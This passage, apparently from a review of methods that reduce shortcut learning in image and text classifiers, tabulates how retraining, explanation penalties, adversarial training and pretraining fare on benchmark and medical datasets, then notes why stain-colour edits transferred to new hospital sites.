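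| Last-layer retraining | Mixed: UrbanCars improved, but reliance remained in medical data | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI | Not tested in the main studies |
| Penalties on explanations | Leaves with the agar replaced | Skin lesions and plant disease | Not tested in the main studies |
| RR-ClArC and CFKD | Brightened hand X-rays for RR-ClArC, squares for both | Most settings with eight exceptions | Not tested in the main studies |
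| Separating features inside the network | Reversed correlation on chest X-rays and eye scans | The same datasets | Not tested in the main studies |
| Adversarial training | Less demographic information in the features | Smaller fairness gaps at the first hospital | Smaller fairness gaps, accuracy gain not shown |
| Better pretraining | Mixed: text classifiers dropped some shortcuts and kept others | Waterbirds, and several image datasets in *Change is Hard* | Not isolated from other advantages |

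The edits by Gao and colleagues worked at new sites because the researchers correctly guessed what would differ there. Training on many stain colours prepares a network for another colour, but not for a lower-resolution scanner or a hospital whose patients have a different mix of tumour types.
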